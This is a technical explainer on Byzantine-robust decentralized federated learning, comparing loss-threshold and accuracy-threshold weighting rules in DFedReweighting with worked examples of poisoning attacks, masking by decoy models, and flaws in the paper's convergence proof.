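# Loss thresholds and accuracy thresholds for weighting client updates in Byzantine-robust federated learning

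## Federated learning, malicious clients and uneven data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions that hold them. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting model update. Because nobody else sees the raw data, nobody can check directly what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A client that may send any update, through malice or a fault, is called Byzantine, after an older computer science problem about generals who cannot trust one another's messages.

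One defence is to test each client's model on trusted examples, give weight zero to models that score worse than a threshold, and average the rest. The score can be the model's loss or its accuracy. *DFedReweighting* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tried both. How much the choice matters depends on how similar the honest clients' data are.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the field its name and its basic algorithm, federated averaging. A server holds the current model, which is in effect a long list of numbers, the parameters. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the model. Each of these clients then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which change in the parameters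 would lower the error on that batch, makes a small step that way, and repeats. It uploads the result, and the server replaces its model with a weighted average,

$$w^{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total over the clients in the average. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for a particular parameter, its new value is 0.8.

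Whether averaging the parameters of separately trained models gives a usable model can depend on whether they started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two models on separate small samples of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and averaged their parameters. When the two models started from different random parameters, the averaged model was bad. When they started from the same parameters, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either original model. Federated averaging meets this second condition because all clients start each round from the same model.

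The decentralized form has no server. In the version that Sun, Li and Wang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Averaging*, analysed, the clients form a network and each exchanges models only with its neighbours. After several local steps, client $i$ computes

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_{l} a_{il}\, w_l ,$$

where the sum runs over its neighbours and itself, and the weights $a_{il}$ are positive and add up to one. At the end there is no single shared model, only one model per client. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, point out what this means for security: each client does the server's job with a partial view of the network, and some clients will have more malicious neighbours than others. Clients still have good reason to take part. In their MNIST experiments the worst client's error rate was 0.29 when everyone trained alone and 0.10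 when clients averaged with their neighbours and nobody attacked.

### Loss and accuracy

A classifier assigns a probability to every possible class. The cross-entropy loss on an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct class. It is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. The loss on a dataset is the average over its examples. Accuracy is the share of examples for which the correct class has the highest probability.

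If a model shown an image of a 4 assigns probability 0.6 to "4", 0.3 to "9", and 0.1 to the other digits combined, its prediction is correct. The image adds 1 to the count of correct predictions, and its loss is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. If the image were a 9, the same probabilities would add 0 to the count, and the loss would be $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$.

### Label skew

When a dataset is split at random among clients, each client's share is a small sample of the whole, and the loss on that share is on average the loss on all the data. Such data are called IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data are rarely IID, since a person's phone holds that person's photographs. Client datasets that come from different distributions are called non-IID. Label skew is one form of this, in which clients hold different classes or the same classes in different proportions.

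Most experiments start from a public dataset, so researchers have to create the skew themselves, usually in one of two ways. The simpler way is to fix the number of classes per client. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients saw only two digits. With one local pass over the data per round and batches of ten, a small convolutional network needed 350 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the sorted data, compared with 34 when the data was shuffled. Zhang and colleagues write LabelSkew(4) for a split in which every client holds four classes with equally many examples of each.

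The other way is Dirichlet sampling, which allows finer gradations between even and uneven data. For each class, the experimenter draws a random set of shares that add up to one, and divides the examples among the clients in those proportions. The shares tend to be more unequal when the parameter $\alpha$ is smaller. With ten clients, the average share is 10% whatever the value of $\alpha$, but the standard deviation of a share is about 21 percentage points at $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 9 at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one or two clients often hold most of a class and several hold almost none of it. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, used $\alpha = 0.1$ with twenty clients and found that each client had no examples of some classes.

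### What attackers send

Plain averaging has no resistance to a malicious client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one Byzantine client can force any weighted average with fixed non-zero weights to any value, provided it knows what the other clients sent. With ten equally weighted clients, it can make the average equal $U$ by sending $10U$ minus the sum of the other nine vectors. Most attacks in the experiments are cruder than this.

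In the Gaussian attack, malicious clients send random noise. Zhang and colleagues drew the attackers' values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 30, which is much larger than the parameters of a typical small classifier. Li and colleagues added much milder noise, with mean and variance both 0.1, to otherwise honest updates. With five of the twenty clients malicious, even this noise reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

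Sign flipping pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest training. In Li and colleagues' version, the attacker reverses the gradient, so its training raises the loss. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the attacker's model parameters by −10. If ten honest clients send roughly the same model $w$ and two attackers send $-10w$, the unweighted average of the twelve is about $-0.83w$, with every parameter's sign reversed.

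A label-flipping attacker follows the training procedure but uses falsified data. With $L$ classes numbered from zero, it changes label $l$ to $L - l - 1$, so that among ten digits a 0 becomes a 9 and a 4 becomes a 5. The resulting update is hard to spot because it comes from ordinary training and has an ordinary size. The harm depends heavily on how skewed the data is. In Li and colleagues' MNIST runs with one gradient step per round and plain averaging, label flipping lowered accuracy only from 97.1% to 96.7% on IID data, but from 96.7% to 79.5% on skewed data. This is probably because every digit has fifteen honest clients to counteract the five attackers when the data is IID, but may have only two or three under strong skew.

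In the all-zero attack, a malicious client sends a model whose parameters are all zero. Such a neural classifier gives every class the same probability for every image, and averaging it with other models pulls their parameters towards zero. A zero gradient, by contrast, only makes the next step smaller and leaves what the model has already learned in place. In the method of Blanchard and colleagues, clients send gradients, and the server substitutes a zero vector when a client fails to reply.

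"A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) is a subtler attack. The attackers estimate the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\delta_i$ of the honest updates for each parameter $i$, then submit a value between $\mu_i - z\delta_i$ and $\mu_i + z\delta_i$, with $z$ small enough that the value passes for an honest one. For example, if the honest values for a parameter have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and $z$ is 0.5, the attackers can submit anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Honest deviations partly cancel when the server averages them, but attackers who all shift the same way add a steady bias to every parameter in every round. The attack depends on variation among the honest updates, which hides the malicious values. Li and colleagues saw this when they compared two datasets. With one gradient step per round, IID data and plain averaging, ALIE had almost no effect on MNIST (97.0% accuracy), where updates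 vary little, but it reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Defences that compare updates with one another

Older defences screen for updates that lie far from the rest. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which takes $n$ updates, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine. For each update, the server sums the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and it keeps the single update with the smallest sum. With twelve clients and two possible attackers, each sum covers the eight nearest updates. Using only near neighbours is meant to prevent collusion. If the sum covered all updates, one attacker could send a very remote update to drag the overall centre away, and a second could place its own update at that false centre and have it selected. A variant, multi-Krum, keeps several updates. The coordinate-wise median and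 the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' values for that parameter, while the trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

According to *Cronus* (2019), a paper on collaborative learning, Krum rests on the assumption that benign updates lie close together. Label skew undermines that. Imagine a parameter that matters for recognising the digit 7, and ten honest clients of whom three hold any 7s. Those three want to raise it and send +0.8, while the other seven send −0.1. The plain mean is 0.17, so the model learns something about 7s. The median is −0.1. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end comes to 0.05. No attacker is present, and the robust rules have thrown away most of what the three clients knew. The theory has the same weak point. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum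 requires honest gradients to be independent draws from one distribution, with a spread that is small relative to the true gradient. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, allowed honest clients to differ and derived an error that further rounds of training do not remove. It is of the order of

$$\frac{\hat b}{\hat n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right),$$

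where $\hat b / \hat n$ is the largest tolerated fraction of Byzantine clients in a round, $\sigma^2$ is the sampling noise in the gradients, $K$ is the number of local steps, and $\zeta^2$ measures how far honest clients' gradients lie from their common average. More local work shrinks the noise term but does nothing for $\zeta^2$.

Some robust aggregation rules lose accuracy on skewed data even when there are no attackers. In Li and colleagues' single-step runs under these conditions, plain averaging reached 96.7% on MNIST, against 78.6% for Krum and 80.1% for the median. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 81.2%, while Krum and the median both ended at 10%. The trimmed mean showed no such loss, but its MNIST scores equal those of plain averaging to two decimal places, which suggests that the server trimmed nothing when there were no attackers to allow for. Under label flipping on skewed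 MNIST, the trimmed mean reached 77.2%, slightly below the 79.5% of plain averaging.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network of ten honest clients and two attackers, with no server. Under the Gaussian attack on MNIST, the median, multi-Krum and trimmed mean scored between 89% and 92% on IID data. On LabelSkew(4) they scored 71.6%, 61.4% and 70.4%, while a reference run without an attack reached 81.3%. The pattern had exceptions. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, for example, multi-Krum under sign flipping scored 76.7% on LabelSkew(4), above the reference of 71.9%.

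### Who holds the scoring data

A model's distance from the others in parameter space is at best an indirect sign of harm. An honest client with unusual data can produce a distant model, and an ALIE attack can do damage with a model that stays close to the rest. A more direct check is to measure how well each model does on a set of examples, called the scoring data, which some party must hold.

In a system with a server, the server is the obvious place to keep the data for testing client updates. Zhang and colleagues cite three earlier defences, FLTrust, Siren and ByGARS, that keep a trusted dataset there. FLTrust uses its dataset to produce a reference update, not to measure performance, and checks whether each client's update points in a similar direction. A server can in principle collect examples of every class, but Li and colleagues note that concern for users' privacy may leave it without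 any such data. A dataset that does not resemble the clients' data overall is also a poor basis for measuring performance.

In Zhang and colleagues' decentralized method, each client scores its own model and its neighbours' on a small sample of its training data. This requires no extra data collection and discloses nothing, but the sample has the same skew as the client's data. Fang and colleagues met a related problem when they adapted FLTrust to a serverless network, using each client's own model as the reference. Under an attack designed against the trimmed mean, the worst client's error on MNIST rose to 0.88. They attributed this partly to clients with very different data mistaking many benign neighbours for malicious ones. Scoring models by performance can lead to the same mistake. If a client has examples of only four digits, an honest neighbour that trained on the other six may score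 badly enough on those four to receive weight zero.

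## How each rule turns a score into a weight

DFedReweighting (Zhang et al., posted December 2025 and later revised) changes only the averaging step at the end of a round, in a network without a server. The user chooses a metric for scoring each model, called the target performance metric, and a formula that converts scores into weights, called the customized reweighting strategy. The loss-threshold rule and the accuracy-threshold rule are two such pairings. They rank the retained models in opposite orders, although their formulas look almost identical.

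### One round at one client

When averaging begins, a client holds the model it has just trained and one model from each neighbour. In their experiments with attackers, Zhang and colleagues used twelve clients and connected each pair with probability 0.7. An honest client in such a network has on average 7.7 neighbours, of which 1.4 are attackers.

The client first draws a sample of its own training set to score models on. The extra computation from using the whole set would add up, because the client tests almost nine models per round, including its own, or about 26,000 over the 3,000 rounds of training. As printed, the algorithm draws a fresh sample every round, so a model that scores badly because of an unlucky sample can score better in the next round.

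The client then computes a score $m_i$ for every model $i$, including its own, and the chosen formula turns the scores into weights $v_i$ that add up to one. The client's new model is the weighted average of all the models. Plain averaging weights each model by dataset size, but here a neighbour with 6,000 examples gets the same weight as one with 600 if their models score the same. Each client computes its weights independently on its own scoring data, so client A may give B's model a weight of 0.4 while B gives A's model zero.

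### Equations 13 and 14

Both rules use the mean threshold: $\mu$ is the average of all the scores the client has just computed. In equation 13 of the revised paper the score is the loss, and the weights are

$$v_i = \frac{\tilde m_i}{\sum_j \tilde m_j}, \qquad \tilde m_i = \begin{cases} m_i & \text{if } m_i \le \mu, \\ 0 & \text{if } m_i > \mu. \end{cases}$$

Equation 14 uses accuracy as the score and reverses the inequalities, so $\tilde m_i$ equals $m_i$ when $m_i \ge \mu$ and zero when $m_i < \mu$. The rest of the formula is the same.

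The notation here differs slightly from the original, which does not make clear that the cut-off applies to the numerator as well as to the sum in the denominator. If it applied only to the denominator, a model with a very large loss would get a very large weight, contrary to the stated purpose of giving attackers a negligible weight or none.

At least one model always passes, because the best score cannot be worse than the average. The threshold also needs no tuning. It falls as losses fall during training and rises when a very bad model arrives.

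In this example, a client has three honest neighbours and one attacker. The scores below are invented but plausible for a client that is partway through training and whose neighbours hold somewhat different data.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy | Weight by equation 13 | Weight by equation 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's own | 0.20 | 94% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Neighbour A | 0.40 | 88% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Neighbour B | 0.60 | 82% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
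| Neighbour C | 0.80 | 76% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Attacker | 8.00 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The mean loss is 2.0 and the mean accuracy is 70%. Both rules exclude the attacker's model and keep the other four, but they weight those four differently.

### Which retained models count most

Equation 14 gives more weight to more accurate models, but Equation 13 makes each retained model's weight proportional to its loss. Neighbour C, which has the highest loss of the four, therefore counts four times as much as the client's own model. The client's own model will usually get the least weight, because it has just trained on the data the scoring sample comes from, while the neighbours' models may have trained on other classes. If the loss of the client's own model in the example fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and nothing else changed, its weight would drop from 10% to about 1%.

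A short identity, which follows from the formula, measures the effect. If $\bar m$ is the plain average of the retained scores and $s^2$ is their variance, the weighted average of the scores is

$$\sum_i v_i\, m_i = \bar m + \frac{s^2}{\bar m}.$$

Both rules therefore raise the weighted average score. Average accuracy improves slightly here, from 85.0% to 85.5%, but average loss worsens, from 0.50 to 0.60.

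The clients in these experiments train softmax regression, a linear classifier whose cross-entropy loss is a convex function of its parameters. The averaged model's loss is therefore at most the weighted average of the separate models' losses. In the example, this upper bound on the scoring data is 0.50 with equal weights and 0.60 with the weights from equation 13. The actual loss could be well below either figure.

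The two formulas also differ in how much their weights can vary. Under equation 14, every retained accuracy lies between the threshold and 100%, so with a threshold of 70% the best model can get at most 1.43 times the weight of the worst. In practice, this is close to a plain average of the retained models. Losses have no such floor, so one retained model can have a loss a hundred times another's, and equation 13 then gives it a hundred times the weight.

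This matters most for an attacker whose model only just passes. Suppose a second attacker joins the example with a model whose loss is 2.0. The mean loss of the six models is still 2.0, so the new model passes, and it gets half of the total weight because it has the highest loss of the five retained models. The first attacker's very poor model helped by raising the mean. If the second attacker's model had an accuracy of 70%, exactly at the accuracy threshold, equation 14 would also retain it, but with a weight of 17%, the smallest of the five. To exploit equation 13 in this way, the attackers would have to estimate how their models will score on data they cannot see, which is harder than sending noise but may still be possible.

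Equation 13 gives more weight to models with higher loss, which might have an accidental benefit under label skew. A neighbour's model often has a high loss because the neighbour trained on classes the client lacks, so giving it more weight brings in knowledge of those classes. That could raise accuracy on a test set with all ten classes but lower it on a test set with only the client's own classes.

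Equation 13 may also be a misprint. Zhang and colleagues argue that good aggregation means "prioritizing those most relevant to the target objective", but the formula ranks the client's best models last. Dividing by the loss could restore the expected order. However, an earlier version of the paper has the same two formulas, numbered 17 and 18, so a misprint would have had to go uncorrected through a revision. Zhang and colleagues give a GitHub address for their code, and the rule that produced their results may differ from the printed one.

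As printed, the two rules differ in the metric, in the order of the weights and in how far apart the weights can be. If one rule does better in an experiment, any of these differences could be the reason. A comparison meant to isolate the metric would have to weight the retained models the same way under both rules, most simply by giving them equal weights.

### The earlier accuracy rule

*Distributional and Byzantine Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Zhang, Xu and Tian, 2025) presents an accuracy-threshold rule called Local Performance Evaluation with Temperature-Scaled Softmax Reweighting (LPE-TSR). Two of the three later worked on DFedReweighting.

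The procedure begins the same way. Each client takes a random sample of its training data, measures the accuracy $a_i$ of every model on it, and uses the mean accuracy $\beta$ as the threshold. The sample, which Zhang and colleagues describe as unbiased in the LPE-TSR paper, is unbiased only with respect to the client's own data and shares that data's skew.

Models with $a_i \le \beta$ get weight zero. The remaining models get weights from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one:

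$$v_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the retained set. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights favour the most accurate models. The ratio of two weights is $e^{(a_i - a_j)/T}$, so only the gap between the accuracies matters. At a very high temperature all retained models count almost equally, and at a very low one the best model takes nearly everything.

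The experiments used $T = 0.1$, at which a lead of ten percentage points multiplies a model's weight by about 2.7. For the four retained models in the example above, this gives weights of 0.50 for the client's own model and 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08 for neighbours A, B and C. Equation 14 gave the same models weights between 0.28 and 0.22. The softmax would need a temperature of about 0.85 to produce weights that even. The two accuracy rules therefore rank the models in the same order, but LPE-TSR keeps a client close to its own model, while equation 14 mixes it almost evenly with its neighbours.

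In the printed algorithm, the formula for $\beta$ averages over as many scores as the client has neighbours, although the client also has a score for its own model. If the average does leave out the client's own model, the threshold is usually slightly lower, since that model tends to score best on the client's data. In the example, it would be 64% instead of 70%. The filter also removes models that score exactly at the threshold. If every model classified 45 of 50 images correctly, none would pass and the client would have nothing to average. Equations 13 and 14 avoid this by keeping models whose score equals the mean.

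Zhang and colleagues remark that a client could use loss or another metric in place of accuracy. Using loss requires reversing the filter's inequality and adding a minus sign to the softmax exponent. Without these changes, the filter would discard the best models because they have the lowest loss, and the softmax would give the most weight to the worst of those left. Equation 13 in the later paper reverses the inequality but does not change the weights to match, which may be why they rise with the loss.

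Zhang and colleagues also used softmax weights in DFedReweighting, but to make accuracy more even across clients when nobody attacks. They computed these weights from accuracy, without a threshold, at temperatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.01, a model that is six percentage points more accurate than another gets about 400 times its weight, so a client whose own model is clearly best on its own data gives its neighbours' models almost no weight. To defend against attackers, they used the proportional weights of equations 13 and 14 instead.

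### What the convergence theorem covers

DFedReweighting has a theorem about how close each client's model gets to its optimum. The two main assumptions are that each client's loss function is $L$-smooth and strongly convex. Smoothness means that the gradient changes between any two points by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Strong convexity means that the function curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, so it has a single minimum. The proof also assumes that the gradients are never larger than some number $G$.

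For a constant step size $\eta$ below $1/(3L)$, the theorem's bound on the squared distance between client $k$'s model after $t+1$ rounds and its optimum $w_k^*$ becomes

$$\|w_k^{t+1} - w_k^*\|^2 \le (1-3\eta L)^{t+1} \sum_i v_i^0 \|w_i^0 - w_k^*\|^2 + \frac{\eta G^2}{3L}\left(1 - (1-3\eta L)^{t+1}\right).$$

The first term shrinks by a constant factor every round. The second term rises towards $\eta G^2/(3L)$. More rounds do not remove this error, but a smaller step size would reduce it.

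The paper states this result for any "appropriate" pairing of metric and weighting formula, but does not define "appropriate". The proof needs only weights that are non-negative and add up to one, and does not use loss, accuracy or the threshold. Equations 13 and 14 therefore get the same guarantee, as would ignoring the scores and weighting every model equally. The theorem cannot show whether loss or accuracy is the better metric, or that either is better than plain averaging.

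The proof is also of little use for analysing attacks. It replaces each model in the average with the result of a gradient step on a client's loss function. Attackers in these experiments have no data and send noise or distorted models, so the replacement is valid only if every attacker has weight zero in every round. The experiments have to test whether a threshold achieves that. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, state a convergence guarantee under poisoning attacks for BALANCE, a rule in which a client accepts a neighbour's model if it is close enough to the client's own.

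Even without attackers, the printed bound fails on a simple example that is not from the paper. The example has one client, with a single parameter $w$ and the loss function $f(w) = w^2/2$, so the gradient is $w$, the minimum is at zero, and $L = 1$. Training starts at $w = 1$ with a step size of 0.1, which is below the required one third. The iterates move from 1 towards 0, and the gradient never exceeds 1 on that interval, so $G = 1$.

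The first step takes $w$ from 1 to 0.9, and the squared error is 0.81. The bound gives

$$0.7 \times 1 + \frac{0.1}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.71 .$$

The true error exceeds the theorem's bound after each of the first fifteen steps. The bound holds from the sixteenth step onwards, but only because its second term has levelled off near 0.033 while the true error keeps falling.

The proof bounds one term in the wrong direction. After one step, the squared error equals the old squared error, plus $\eta^2$ times the squared gradient, minus $2\eta$ times the product of the gradient and the distance to the minimum. In the example this is $1 + 0.01 - 0.2 = 0.81$. An upper bound on the whole expression requires a lower bound on the subtracted term. The proof uses an upper bound instead, so it subtracts 0.3 rather than the true value of 0.2 and gets 0.71.

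For a single client, the standard correction uses strong convexity to bound the product from below. The shrinking factor becomes $1 - 2\eta c$, where $c$ is the curvature of the fixed parabola in the definition of strong convexity. In the example, $c = 1$ and the corrected bound is exactly 0.81.

The repair does not extend to clients with different data if $w_k^*$ minimizes client $k$'s own loss, as assumed in the earlier version of the proof. Suppose two honest clients have losses $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w+1)^2/2$, both start at $w = 0$, and each gives the two models equal weights. With a step size of 0.1, local training moves one client to 0.1 and the other to −0.1, and averaging returns both to zero. This repeats every round, so each client stays at a squared distance of 1 from its own minimum, while the theorem's bound falls towards 0.033.

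Softmax regression, the model in the experiments, also violates the assumptions unless training adds a penalty on large parameters. Adding the same vector to every class's parameters leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the loss is flat in some directions and is not strongly convex.

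## Why the two scores separate attackers differently

Both rules assume that a model trained honestly, on data related to the scoring data, should predict the scoring data tolerably well. A model made of noise, or one with its signs reversed, usually does not. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses loss to separate the two. The server measures the loss of each client's model on a small trusted dataset and averages only the low-loss group. *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) uses accuracy. It assumes that honest clients' models converge to a common solution and attackers' models to a worse one, so attackers should end up near the bottom when the server sorts the models by accuracy on a shared validation set.

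The argument is strongest when the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. The server keeps an attacker's model only if its loss is at least as low as every honest client's, so whoever sent the chosen model, its loss on the scoring data is no higher than the honest clients' average. To extend this from the scoring data to the whole population, Kritharakis and colleagues assume that a model's losses on the two never differ by more than some $\delta$. The chosen model's population loss then exceeds the honest average by at most $2\delta$. With cross-entropy, the assumption requires some limit on the size of the parameters, because multiplying a softmax-regression model's parameters by a large number usually also multiplies the gap between its losses on two datasets.

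The threshold rules protect less because they keep several models. Under the loss rule, every retained model has a loss no higher than the threshold. For softmax regression, whose loss is convex, the averaged model's loss on the scoring data cannot exceed the threshold either. A threshold of 0.9 therefore limits the damage attackers can do in one round, but a threshold of 88, which the attackers' own scores help to set, barely limits it.

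Scoring also detects harm only if it shows up on the scoring data. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes attacks that raise test error indiscriminately from targeted attacks, such as backdoors, which cause chosen mistakes on chosen inputs and leave the error on other inputs unchanged. A model with a backdoor can therefore score well under both rules.

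### How far one model can move the mean

For each class, softmax regression multiplies each pixel value by a parameter and adds up the results. The total is the class's logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. When the logits are far apart, the loss on an image is almost exactly the gap between the highest logit and the correct class's logit. Larger parameters can widen this gap without limit.

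Zhang and colleagues simulated a Gaussian attack by drawing the attackers' parameters with a standard deviation of 30. For a typical MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the logits of such a model have a standard deviation of about 280. The highest of ten random logits lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so a rough estimate of the expected loss is 430. A model that assigns all ten digits the same probability has a loss of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, but both models have an accuracy of about 10%.

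Sign flipping also produces large losses. If an honest model's logit for the correct class is 8 above its lowest logit, multiplying all the parameters by −10 puts the correct class 80 below the new highest logit, so the loss is at least 80. The flipped model predicts whichever class the honest model ranked last, so its accuracy may drop to nearly zero, the lowest possible value.

This gives loss an advantage in the first rounds of training, when honest models are barely better than guessing. Either pure noise or a model that has just started to learn could have an accuracy of 12%, but noise with a standard deviation of 30 could not plausibly produce a loss as low as 2.2.

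The same lack of an upper limit on loss becomes a weakness when the client averages the scores to get its threshold. With eight models, each score makes up one eighth of the mean. A model whose accuracy falls from 100% to zero lowers the mean accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, the most any one model can. A model whose loss rises from 1 to 401 raises the mean loss by 50, and if its loss rises to 4,001, the mean rises by 500.

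Statisticians measure this sensitivity with the breakdown value, the smallest proportion of the data whose replacement can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give it as $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ values, the worst possible result, because replacing a single value is enough. Li and colleagues cite the same figure to explain why plain averaging of client updates is unsafe. A threshold rule that uses the mean loss therefore removes this weakness from the parameters but reintroduces it in the scores. The mean accuracy stays between 0 and 1, so attackers can shift it only within that range.

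### Six honest models and two attackers

A constructed example shows what this does to the two rules. A client has six honest models to score, including its own:

| Honest model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Two attackers add their models. The client computes the mean of all eight scores and applies equation 13 to the losses or equation 14 to the accuracies. The results depend on what the attackers send:

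| Attack | Rule | Attackers' scores | Threshold | Honest models kept | Attackers' total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | Loss | 300 and 400 | 88.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Crude | Accuracy | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.554 | 4 | 0 |
| Subtle | Loss | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.925 | 4 | 40% |
| Subtle | Accuracy | 0.74 and 0.74 | 0.714 | 3 | 36% |
| Decoy | Loss | 400 and 5 | 51.4 | 6 | 46% |
| Decoy | Accuracy | 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.560 | 4 | 0 |

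Against crude attackers, both rules exclude the two noise models, but only the loss rule keeps all six honest ones. The attackers' enormous losses raise the loss threshold to 88.2, which every honest model meets, although the rule would exclude two of them if nobody attacked. The accuracy threshold, which is the mean accuracy, falls only to 0.554, so honest models 5 and 6 are excluded, model 5 by less than half a percentage point.

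Attackers cannot push the accuracy threshold below model 6's accuracy of 0.40. Even if both attackers had an accuracy of zero, the mean would still be 0.529. When a fraction $q$ of the models comes from attackers and the honest models' mean accuracy is $\bar a$, the threshold cannot fall below $(1-q)\bar a$. Attackers can, however, raise the loss threshold without limit.

Equation 13 keeps all six models but weights them unequally, giving model 6 a weight of 34% and model 1 a weight of 7%. Equation 14 keeps four models and gives each a weight between 21% and 27%.

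ALIE hides malicious values within the normal variation among honest updates, so its scores can fall in the middle of the honest range. In this example, both rules keep the attackers and exclude honest models. The loss rule excludes models 5 and 6, and the accuracy rule excludes models 4, 5 and 6.

A short calculation gives the exact condition. Suppose $h$ honest models have losses that add up to $H$, and $f$ attackers all have the loss $x$. They pass when

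$$x \le \frac{H + f x}{h + f}, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad x \le \frac{H}{h}.$$

Attackers with equal losses therefore pass exactly when their loss is no higher than the average loss of the honest models, and attackers with equal accuracies pass exactly when their accuracy is no lower than the honest average. In the example, the attackers need a loss of at most 0.967 or an accuracy of at least 0.705. The condition does not depend on the number of attackers, so adding more does not make it easier to pass, but it does increase their combined weight once they have passed.

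The difference between 40% and 36% comes from the weighting formulas, so it is weak evidence about the two metrics. If the client weighted the retained models equally, the order would reverse: the attackers would have two of six shares (33%) under the loss rule and two of five (40%) under the accuracy rule.

In the third attack, the first attacker sends a wrecked model as a decoy. Its loss of 400 is far too high to pass, but it raises the threshold to 51.4, and the second attacker passes with a loss of 5, more than twice that of the worst honest model. Because equation 13 weights retained models by their loss, the second attacker gets 46% of the total weight. With equal weights it would get one seventh, or 14%.

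If the six honest clients all sent the same parameters $w$ and the second attacker, with its 46% weight, sent $-w$, the parameters would nearly cancel out, and the client's average would be about $0.07w$. With equal weights it would be $0.71w$.

The attackers could do much more damage. If the decoy's loss is 400, the second model passes as long as its own loss is at most $(5.8 + 400)/7$, or about 58, where 5.8 is the sum of the honest losses. A model at that limit would get 91% of the weight, and the average in the simplified picture would become about $-0.82w$, with the sign of every parameter reversed. A larger decoy loss raises the limit in proportion.

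The decoy achieves little against the accuracy rule. Even a decoy with zero accuracy only lowers the second attacker's required accuracy from 0.705 to 0.604. The attackers' models in the table have accuracies of 0.10 and 0.15, so both fail. Honest models 5 and 6 also fail.

A wrecked model can raise the loss threshold without limit, and a high threshold admits both weak honest models and moderately bad attackers. The loss rule therefore keeps more honest models than the accuracy rule under the crude attack, but it is less safe against the decoy.

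### Masking

In robust statistics, the decoy effect is called masking. *Outliagnostics* (2019), a paper on visualizing outliers, defines one outlier as masking another if the second stands out only after the first is removed. In the example, removing the model whose loss is 400 leaves seven losses with a mean of 1.54, and the second attacker's loss of 5 is then clearly too high. The honest model with a loss of 2.0 would also fail. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces discussion of masking back to a 1974 work by the statistician Frank Hampel.

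Rousseeuw and Hubert show how an outlier can escape detection, using five measurements with a mean of 6.29: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean rises to 17.65 and the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 25.41. A common test flags a value when it lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The test misses the wrong measurement, which lies only 1.79 standard deviations away because it has moved the mean towards itself and inflated the standard deviation.

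In a sample of five, no value can be more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. For a single outlier among $n$ values, the limit is $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which is 2.47 when $n$ is 8. A client comparing eight models could therefore never exclude any of them if its threshold were above this limit. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) shows that the limit falls as the number of outliers rises. If six of eight values are identical and the other two are equal outliers, the limit is 1.62.

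The mean threshold is somewhat stronger. It does not divide by the standard deviation, so the model with the highest loss always fails unless all eight losses are equal. A decoy with a high loss can therefore hide an accomplice but not itself. The accomplice's loss also has to be much lower than the decoy's. With eight models, the accomplice passes only if the decoy's loss plus the honest losses add up to at least seven times its own loss. With $n$ models the factor is $n-1$, so a larger neighbourhood requires a more extreme decoy.

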